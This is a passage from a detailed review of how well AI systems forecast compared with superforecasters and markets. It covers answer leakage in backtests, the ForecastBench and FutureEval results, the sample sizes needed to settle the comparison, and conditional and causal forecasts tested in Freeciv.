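Mantic's training questions, however, run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some of them are later than the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained on who won an election has a clue about who won the primaries. Mantic's test questions were new to the model, but part of its gain could be knowledge of 2025 rather than skill. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by starting their test after the last training question had resolved.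 They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues think even date order has a drawback, since a model that always knows what happened last week practises only short-range forecasting.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on questions that are still open, with rewards given as they resolve. Forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. Using open questions removes the risk that the outcome is already online, but training is slower than on past questions because each reward comes only when the question resolves.

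### How answers leak into a backtest

A backtest is fair only if the system has no information from after the forecast date. When such information reaches the system, it is called leakage, and it often comes from search. Most search engines can filter results by date, but the filters often let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, retrieving about 100 pages for each with the cutoff set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

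Publishers update old pages without changing the date. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google's date filter let through a missile database from 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that didn't reveal the answer itself but appeared beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. For example, a timeline of conflict between America and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

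To measure how leaked answers affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that leaked nothing, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. They chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so scores in a typical backtest would be less inflated.

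Better filters reduce leakage. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a second check to the date filter, because a page with an old date may contain newer text. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 audited search results (1.37%) still leaked after passing its filter. Paleka and colleagues note that deleting an updated page also deletes its original text, which makes the backtest too easy if that text would have misled a forecaster at the time. Search rankings also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently shows the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search engines and used monthly snapshots of news instead.

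None of this helps if the model learned the answer in training. Developers publish cutoff dates, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these mark when a model's answers become unreliable and don't guarantee that it has seen nothing later. The only safe limit is the model's release date, which leaves few usable questions for a new model. Researchers could use older questions if they could tell a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date.

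*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to, using nine models and 477 questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after all the cutoffs. The models did much better on the older questions, as one would expect if they had seen the answers. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The other 52% is the share of the gap that remained, though people sometimes misquote it as a 52% difference in Brier scores. On politics and geopolitics, the instruction closed only a third of the gap. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem, because about 98% of the explanations didn't refer to later events.

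The remaining gap isn't necessarily all leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, because a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff. The same effect could account for part of what Li and colleagues measured. Their best evidence for leakage comes from questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, which is hard to explain without leakage because GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

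Zhang and Stadie also show that even a faint memory of the outcome can badly distort a backtest. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer. They think researchers can still make backtests usable by checking for a sudden jump in error at a model's cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. Five models looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison, but Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. These methods are for models without search tools, so they don't solve the problem of edited pages.

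Questions can also give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the answer is being graded in 2025 can work out that it must be No, because a Yes couldn't have come before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. Questions written afterwards from news stories have a different flaw, since journalists mostly report things that happened. For example, nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so the existence of the question suggests that one did.

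### Claims to match the best human forecasters

In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced that language models were "superhuman forecasters". In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before Platt scaling, a correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Critics also suspected leakage through search, and the researcher Danny Halawi did not reproduce the result when he informally tested the system on other questions. The comparison was also with an ordinary crowd rather than with superforecasters.

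The AIA Forecaster has a much stronger claim to match superforecasters. On the 498 ForecastBench questions it scored 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast on each question. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the claim is parity, meaning that the system's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of the best human forecasters. Without Platt scaling, the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. But it still scored better when Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts too, using the constant that gave them the best score.

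Some of the system's accuracy came from seeing market prices. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, it scored 0.075 when it could see the market price and 0.085 when it couldn't, while the superforecasters scored 0.074 (lower is better). On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A mixture of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so adding the system's forecasts still improved on the market alone.

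Alur and colleagues used a language model to check 4,411 search results for leakage, then read 502 of them by hand to measure the model's error rate. From this they estimated that 1.65% of results leaked. Removing every flagged result barely changed the forecasting score. Replacing the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags worsened the score by 0.0007, much less than the lead over the superforecasters. This is good evidence that leakage didn't produce the forecasting result, though the model missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the hand-read sample. The share of questions affected could also be well above 1.65%, since ten agents search on each question.

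Their own report illustrates that fast feedback speeds up progress only if someone has made sure that it measures forecasting. When they tried different models on the harder set, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, better than the market. But 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and the model was better than the others at exploiting the leaks. An automated research process of the kind Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt imagine, which keeps whatever improves the score, would have chosen this model.

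Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, where leakage of this kind was impossible. Of the prediction markets they had collected, 64 closed in time to be scored, all within about eleven days of the forecast. The system's Brier score was 0.100 and the market's was 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than saying 50% every time, so it clearly needed current information. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 questions are too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate. No superforecasters took part in the test.

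## Live contests between AI systems and top human forecasters

Two larger contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, test AI systems against top human forecasters on questions whose answers aren't yet known. The human forecasters had a clear lead in both during 2025. By the summer of 2026 that lead was too small to distinguish from chance, though neither contest has shown that AI systems are better.

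### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, like the automatically generated one about riots in the Philippines, and half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often need judgement about one-off events. Forecasters do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits language models.

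ForecastBench's human benchmark is the median forecast on each question from 39 superforecasters, who took part once, in July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered only newer questions, so comparing ordinary Brier scores could favour whichever side had the easier questions.

The organisers therefore use difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, which subtract an estimate of how hard each question was. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the calculation from the benchmark's published code. On a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market probability was 70%, a forecaster gave 80% and the event happened. The forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how other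 forecasters did. In the institute's simulations, adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough of its questions have resolved to make its ranking fairly stable. It can appear after about ten days on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

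In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this lead was equivalent to about a year of progress. They extrapolated that AI would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity in July. The superforecasters were still first overall, but their lead over Cassi's system had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

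A p-value of 0.14 is mild evidence that the superforecasters are better, so these results don't show that the systems are equally good. The case for parity is much stronger for Cassi, whose system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

The published scores can give a misleading picture of this progress. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. It looks as though the superforecasters got worse and AI barely improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts hadn't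 changed at all. If s is the adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions so far, the index is

100 × (1 − √(C + s)).

C rose by 37% between April and August, which lowered everyone's index, but AI systems improved a lot. The published figures imply that the best AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better, while the superforecasters stayed at 0.017 better.

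### FutureEval

FutureEval compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. In spring 2026, ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the questions that Metaculus gave to the bots. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. For the bot team, it chose ten bots based on their results on other questions.

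Metaculus compares the teams with the logarithmic head-to-head score described earlier. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 49%, the score would be about −20. The last column below converts each season's average in this way.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% |
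|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 59.8% |

Ben Wilson, who runs these comparisons at Metaculus, reports the summer figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The reported two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead implies the interval in the table. That interval is wider than the spring one, so the summer contest was less precise, even though its result was closer to zero.

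People did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. But each Pro could learn from nine colleagues, so these rankings don't show how well a person would do alone. Sharing may also have made the Pros' forecasts more alike, so combining them may have helped less than combining the ten bots, which mostly came from different developers. That could be why the teams finished so close together. Adding more bots doesn't always help, though, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

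The Pro team did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the average American petrol price in April. They trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, though the multiple-choice figure is based on only nine questions. On numeric questions, the site rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, which protects bots from their worst mistakes.

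Part of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better scaffolds. Metaculus runs its own bots with nearly the same simple prompt every season. Its best bot came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second out of 96 in the next, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that scaffolds are still improving and that language models now make much better use of them. Newer models are also part of the explanation, because other developers could switch to them during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots the same. In a survey after the contest, nine of the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus said they had used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in Metaculus' best bot.

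### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with about 50 or 60 questions each season. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes a news article reporting that the top bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025. In the next Cup, Mantic's bot came eighth out of 549, becoming the first bot to reach the top ten.

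In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen finished third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. The fall Cup, which opened eight days later, runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no final result yet.

Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close. Their main advantage, in his view, is that they can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. But he says AI systems still can't open some web pages that people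 can read, and they sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. This evidence is fairly weak because most contestants are amateurs and there are few questions. De Neufville himself compares the results to exhibition matches. FutureEval is a better test of whether AI can match the best human forecasters, because Metaculus chose both teams before seeing how they did on the shared questions.

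### What the samples can settle

The spring FutureEval result shows how hard it is to confirm a small lead. Its 95% interval extends 3.62 points, or 1.98 standard errors, either side of the average, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. The standard error is the spread of scores on individual questions divided by the square root of the number of questions, so with 99 questions the spread is about 1.8 × √99, or 18 points.

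Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For this, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. To confirm a lead of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need

(2.8 × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions.

At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years. The models would change many times before then, so the contest could never show whether the spring 2026 bots were slightly worse than the Pros.

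A contest with 99 questions can reliably detect a difference of about five points, which is easily enough to show the Pros' leads in 2025. The bot team improved by 18.8 points from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026. That is about four times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, although the two contests used different questions. The spread of scores on individual questions also fell, from about 42 points to 18, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts became more similar.

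Combining the spring and summer results, with more weight on the more precise spring ones, gives an average of about −1.0 and a 95% interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1. At the bottom of that range, the bots would give 57.6% to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%. Few decisions would depend on such a small difference, so speed and cost probably matter more to users. Anthony Vassalo co-directs a forecasting initiative at the research organisation RAND. In the article that Guild of Scientific Troubadours quotes, he says human forecasters would need months just to make initial forecasts on all the questions RAND wants to follow. AI systems could redo all of those forecasts every day.

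On ForecastBench, AI systems keep answering new questions, but only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024 have resolved. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions, but the intervals that Dominus reports imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this lead. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if Cassi answered thousands more questions, because the human score would still depend on those 57.

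### Many attempts

AI developers can enter ForecastBench repeatedly, while the superforecasters took part once. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, some superforecasters worried that a system would eventually pass them by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several of their comments.

The worry is reasonable. Suppose 20 systems all have exactly the market's accuracy, and each one's score has a standard error of 0.009, about the same as Cassi's on market questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to beat the market by about 0.017 on average, which is as large as the superforecasters' advantage over the market. The real effect is smaller, because the systems answer many of the same questions and their errors tend to be correlated. The 50-day wait makes scores more stable,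 but it doesn't remove the advantage of having many entries.

Results on new questions are a better check. Cassi's system came sixth among 173 bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament and was fourth in the summer Cup on 20 August. A system that reached the top of ForecastBench purely by luck would be unlikely to do this well in both. FutureEval's comparison with the Pros also avoids the problem, because Metaculus chooses the bot team on one set of questions and scores it on another.

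### Starting from the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. This makes a good score harder to interpret, because a system could do fairly well by copying the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the correlation comes from the institute's own earlier research.

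Dominus examined the problem using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Two did significantly better, but neither result remained significant after a correction for running so many tests, which is necessary because some entries will look better than the market by chance. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could plausibly have been as accurate as the market. If all of them were, about two would pass an uncorrected test by luck.

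Those two were Cassi's system, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is fair to consider their uncorrected results too. The uncorrected results are decent evidence that each adds something to the market, but there is no firm evidence of this after the correction, and neither set of results gives a reason to prefer the superforecasters.

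Dominus describes the entries as failing to beat "the price they were shown", which is slightly inaccurate. The adjusted scores compare them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. On the questions where both prices are known, the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so to pass, an entry had to do somewhat better than copy the earlier price. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because systems on this leaderboard have tools, and many could presumably look the price up.

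An entry that copied the market price it was shown would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, at least as high as 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. The institute's own models averaged 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. These models are much simpler than the top systems, but their results are a reason for caution about AI forecasts on questions that have no market.

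Cassi's system also uses the market price openly. In the version Bastani and colleagues described, it first makes its own forecast and then compares it with the market's. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters had the same prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Both sides' scores therefore measure how much they could add to a market price. A hospital or ministry asking about its own plans usually won't have a market price to start from.

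FutureEval is somewhat reassuring because the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Some of its questions may have had market prices elsewhere, but both teams could look for them.

### An old human baseline

Good Judgment objects to the parity claim mainly because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, while discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. It cites experiments from the original Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

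The age of the forecasts is a problem only if superforecasters would do better today, relative to the difficulty of the questions. They might, since AI can now help them with research, and de Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it this way. But a new contest would then compare AI systems with people using AI, unless the organisers forbade it. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts the related criticism that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as the two sets of questions grow further apart in time.

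Other people think the comparison is unfair to AI. A commenter under an earlier announcement by Bastani and colleagues noted that the comparison sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. ForecastBench therefore gives the superforecasters the benefit of combining their forecasts, though not of discussing them.

FutureEval is the strongest reply to Good Judgment, because its Pros are current forecasters who can discuss each question and revise their answers. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads in Metaculus' contests as support for its position. Those leads had almost disappeared in the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published that September and December. But the Pros had only three days for each question, so FutureEval doesn't test how well people forecast when they can follow a situation for months.

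Good Judgment also objects that many of ForecastBench's market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. The company says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small. FutureEval answers part of the objection about question types, because it covers geopolitics, law and technology as well as economic statistics. But its questions also have clear answers within months, and they may be easier to research than those Good Judgment's clients ask.

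Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, which it relied on heavily. Superforecasters did better than the market, partly because they were more confident. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, but a 100% forecast improved the Brier score on that decision by only 0.0064 compared with a 92% forecast. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered about 14 at most. For the AI system, it was also a backtest, with controls against leakage.

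The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had reported no results by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to go out of date like the first, and would prefer a continuous public contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

A new round would also have to be much larger to settle who is ahead. If Cassi's true lead on market questions were 0.0047, the organisers would need superforecasters' predictions on about 1,500 resolved questions to confirm it, even if they knew Cassi's accuracy exactly. They could use fewer questions if people and AI systems answered the same ones at the same time, because a surprising outcome would then affect both scores.

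## Conditional, causal and open-ended questions

Almost every question in these contests asks whether something will happen, or how large a number will be, within a few months. AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on such questions. But a minister considering a carbon tax mainly wants to know what the tax would do, and may also want to know why, and whether they are worrying about the wrong thing. Contest scores are only indirect evidence that AI can help with these other questions.

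AI accuracy varies a lot even within the usual format, which is some reason to expect worse accuracy outside it. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving language models news articles made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. The models sometimes gave rumours or recent events too much weight, or drifted from the question's definitions.

### Why most conditional forecasts never get a score

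Suppose the minister asks how likely unemployment is to rise if Parliament passes the tax. The answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event (B) given that another (A) happens, written P(B | A). If Parliament rejects the tax, nobody can score the forecast. Prediction markets have to refund everyone's money when the condition fails, which Alexander thinks is partly why they have been slow to try such questions.

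Many policies that people want to ask about are unlikely to pass. In the earlier example, telling two decent forecasters apart took about 340 resolved questions. If every question had a condition with a 10% chance of coming true, the organisers would need to ask about 3,400 to get that many resolved.

A forecaster can instead give two probabilities, one with the tax and one without it. Only one of them can be scored, usually the one that assumes no change. The difference between them can never be scored, because only one of the two futures happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formalizes this distinction between observable and counterfactual conditions.

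The same paper describes an advantage of conditional forecasts. A public forecast of famine might bring in enough food aid to prevent the famine, which would make the forecast wrong. In some situations like this, no single forecast can be correct. A forecaster could avoid the problem by giving the chance of famine with the aid and the chance without it.

Researchers can at least check whether a system's forecasts are consistent. The chance of B must equal P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A). If a system gives the tax a 10% chance of passing, and puts the chance of rising unemployment at 50% with the tax and 30% without it, its overall forecast for rising unemployment should be 32%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but in tests of several language-model forecasters, consistency on conditional probabilities had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on ordinary questions.

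Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes how the company's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition together, so that the difference doesn't just reflect variation between separate runs. Conditional forecasts are also common in work on catastrophic risk, where forecasts are even harder to score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four AI models make similar forecasts. Their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 if AI advanced faster over six months than each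 model had predicted as most likely.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A causal forecast estimates how much an action would change the probability of an outcome. A conditional forecast can be accurate and still be completely misleading about that effect. In Alexander's election example, a bad economy makes the opposition more likely to win, and bad economies tend to last, so an opposition win predicts a bad economy even if it does nothing to cause one.

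The table shows 1,000 imaginary elections, half of them held in a bad economy. The opposition wins 70% of the elections held in a bad economy and 30% of the others. The election result has no effect on the economy.

| Economy at the election | Winner | Elections | Bad economy a year later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Opposition | 350 | 280 | 80% |
| Bad | Government | 150 | 120 | 80% |
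| Good | Opposition | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Good | Government | 350 | 70 | 20% |

The economy is bad a year later in 310 of the 500 elections the opposition wins (62%) and in 190 of the 500 the government wins (38%). A perfect conditional forecaster would report this gap of 24 percentage points. Holding the starting economy fixed removes the gap, because the economy is bad a year later in 80% of cases for both winners in the top two rows and 20% for both in the bottom two.

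The gap between the two conditional forecasts can even have the opposite sign to the causal effect. Suppose an opposition win lowers the chance of a bad economy by five points, to 75% after a bad start and 15% after a good one. The conditional forecast after an opposition win is then 57%, 19 points higher than after a government win.

The general formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z),

where X is the election result, Y is the later economy and z is each possible starting economy. The term do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of just observing it. In the second version of the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 15% = 45% for an opposition win and 50% for a government win, which is the correct five-point benefit.

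People at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI could do this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. It would be crazy to ask human forecasters to cover them all, but with an AI system it would only cost more. Even with many variables, one missing common cause can bias the result, and holding fixed something that the election itself changes, such as next year's tax rates, removes part of the effect. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

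FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of how a conditional forecast can mislead. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without an American law pausing the most advanced AI training before the end of 2026. The model's forecasts were 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that such a law would almost certainly follow some major shock, which would also make the damage more likely. This is good reasoning about the question as asked, but a legislator who saw only the two numbers might conclude that a pause was extremely dangerous.

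FutureSearch's remedy is to make causal forecasts only for a specific decision-maker who supplies the background, is deciding soon and can't easily reverse the choice. The system forecasts the outcome under each option as if advising this person, allowing for how everyone else would react. A charity deciding whether to fund an application fits these conditions well, but a vote in Congress doesn't. FutureSearch thinks the method works about as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but this is an impression from reading the system's reasoning. It has a track record for its ordinary forecasts but reports no test of the causal ones.

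A charity could create such a test by making some of its decisions at random. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, describes the same problem in prediction markets that advise on decisions, when the decision-maker knows something the traders don't. One of his suggestions is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted. Random rejections have no common cause with the outcome, so comparing them with the accepted proposals shows the effect of acceptance.

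Suppose a grant raises a project's chance of success from 40% to 50%. A charity that rejected 5% of its approved applications at random would need about 2,000 approved applications before the difference in success rates between funded and rejected projects reached twice its standard error. A large funder might manage that over several years, or several smaller funders could pool their results.

Conditional forecasts can be useful even when nobody has a good causal forecast. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI systems with access to companies' internal research should forecast the chance of disaster if a company continues as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what each regulation would achieve are more relevant in principle, but thinks they would depend heavily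 on the details. A conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without identifying the right one. But it has the same weakness as the election forecast. If companies release only the models they have found to be safe, the forecast risk given release will be lower than the risk if a release were forced.

### Testing causal forecasts in a game

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, though Alexander gives no figures. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They hoped to have a better measure within a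 few months.

The institute has also found a way to score causal forecasts, using the strategy game Freeciv, in which players build up civilisations over hundreds of turns and a computer can play every civilisation. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on each civilisation's cities, technology, money and wars. The forecaster predicts the state of the game between 30 and 210 turns later. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing and play on to see what happens.

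They tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. They compared each model's original forecast with the one it made after learning of the change, scoring both against what happened in the changed world. Learning of the change improved the average score of all nine models, by 0.013 to 0.062.

They could still be badly wrong. In one of these pilots, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The conditional wording evidently didn't cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and they haven't yet released the part of the benchmark that would test ordinary conditional forecasts alongside causal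 ones.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far, from a much larger Freeciv test with 475 worlds and 11 models. The study ran four versions from each suitable saved game: the unchanged game, a repeat of it, one with a real change and one with a trivial placebo change. The real changes included adding money or altering a ruler's personality.

A model's score for predicting the size of an effect is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from predicting no effect. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If a change adds two cities and a model predicts five, the model is off by three and a prediction of no effect is off by two, so the model scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

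All 11 models scored below zero in the main setting. Claude Opus 5 was the best at −0.08, and nine models were below −0.3. Ten of the 11 predicted the direction of effects better than chance. If guessing is right half the time, Opus 5 was right about 65% of the time. The main problem was overreaction. Opus 5 changed its forecasts 88% as much for placebo changes as for real ones, and several models changed theirs more for the placebos.

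Models that were better at ordinary forecasting weren't reliably better at predicting effects or giving advice. GLM-5.3 was best at predicting quantities in the unchanged games, but it scored only about half as high as Opus 5 on predicting the direction of effects. Similarly, when four models advised an AI player on its plans, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to improve the player's results, while Kimi K3, which was better than both at ordinary forecasting, appeared to make them slightly worse. The advice comparison is suggestive at best because it included only four models.

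When Li, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from other worlds, its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13. They think the highest possible score is about 0.39, because some of what happens in the game is random. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, which the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard was already using in September.

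It is unclear how much of this applies outside the game. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts could be similar in both. Overall CivWorldBench scores correlate with scores on real forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covers only four to six models. Those leaderboards contain ordinary questions, so the correlations don't show whether a model that is good at causal questions in Freeciv would also be good at them in the real world.

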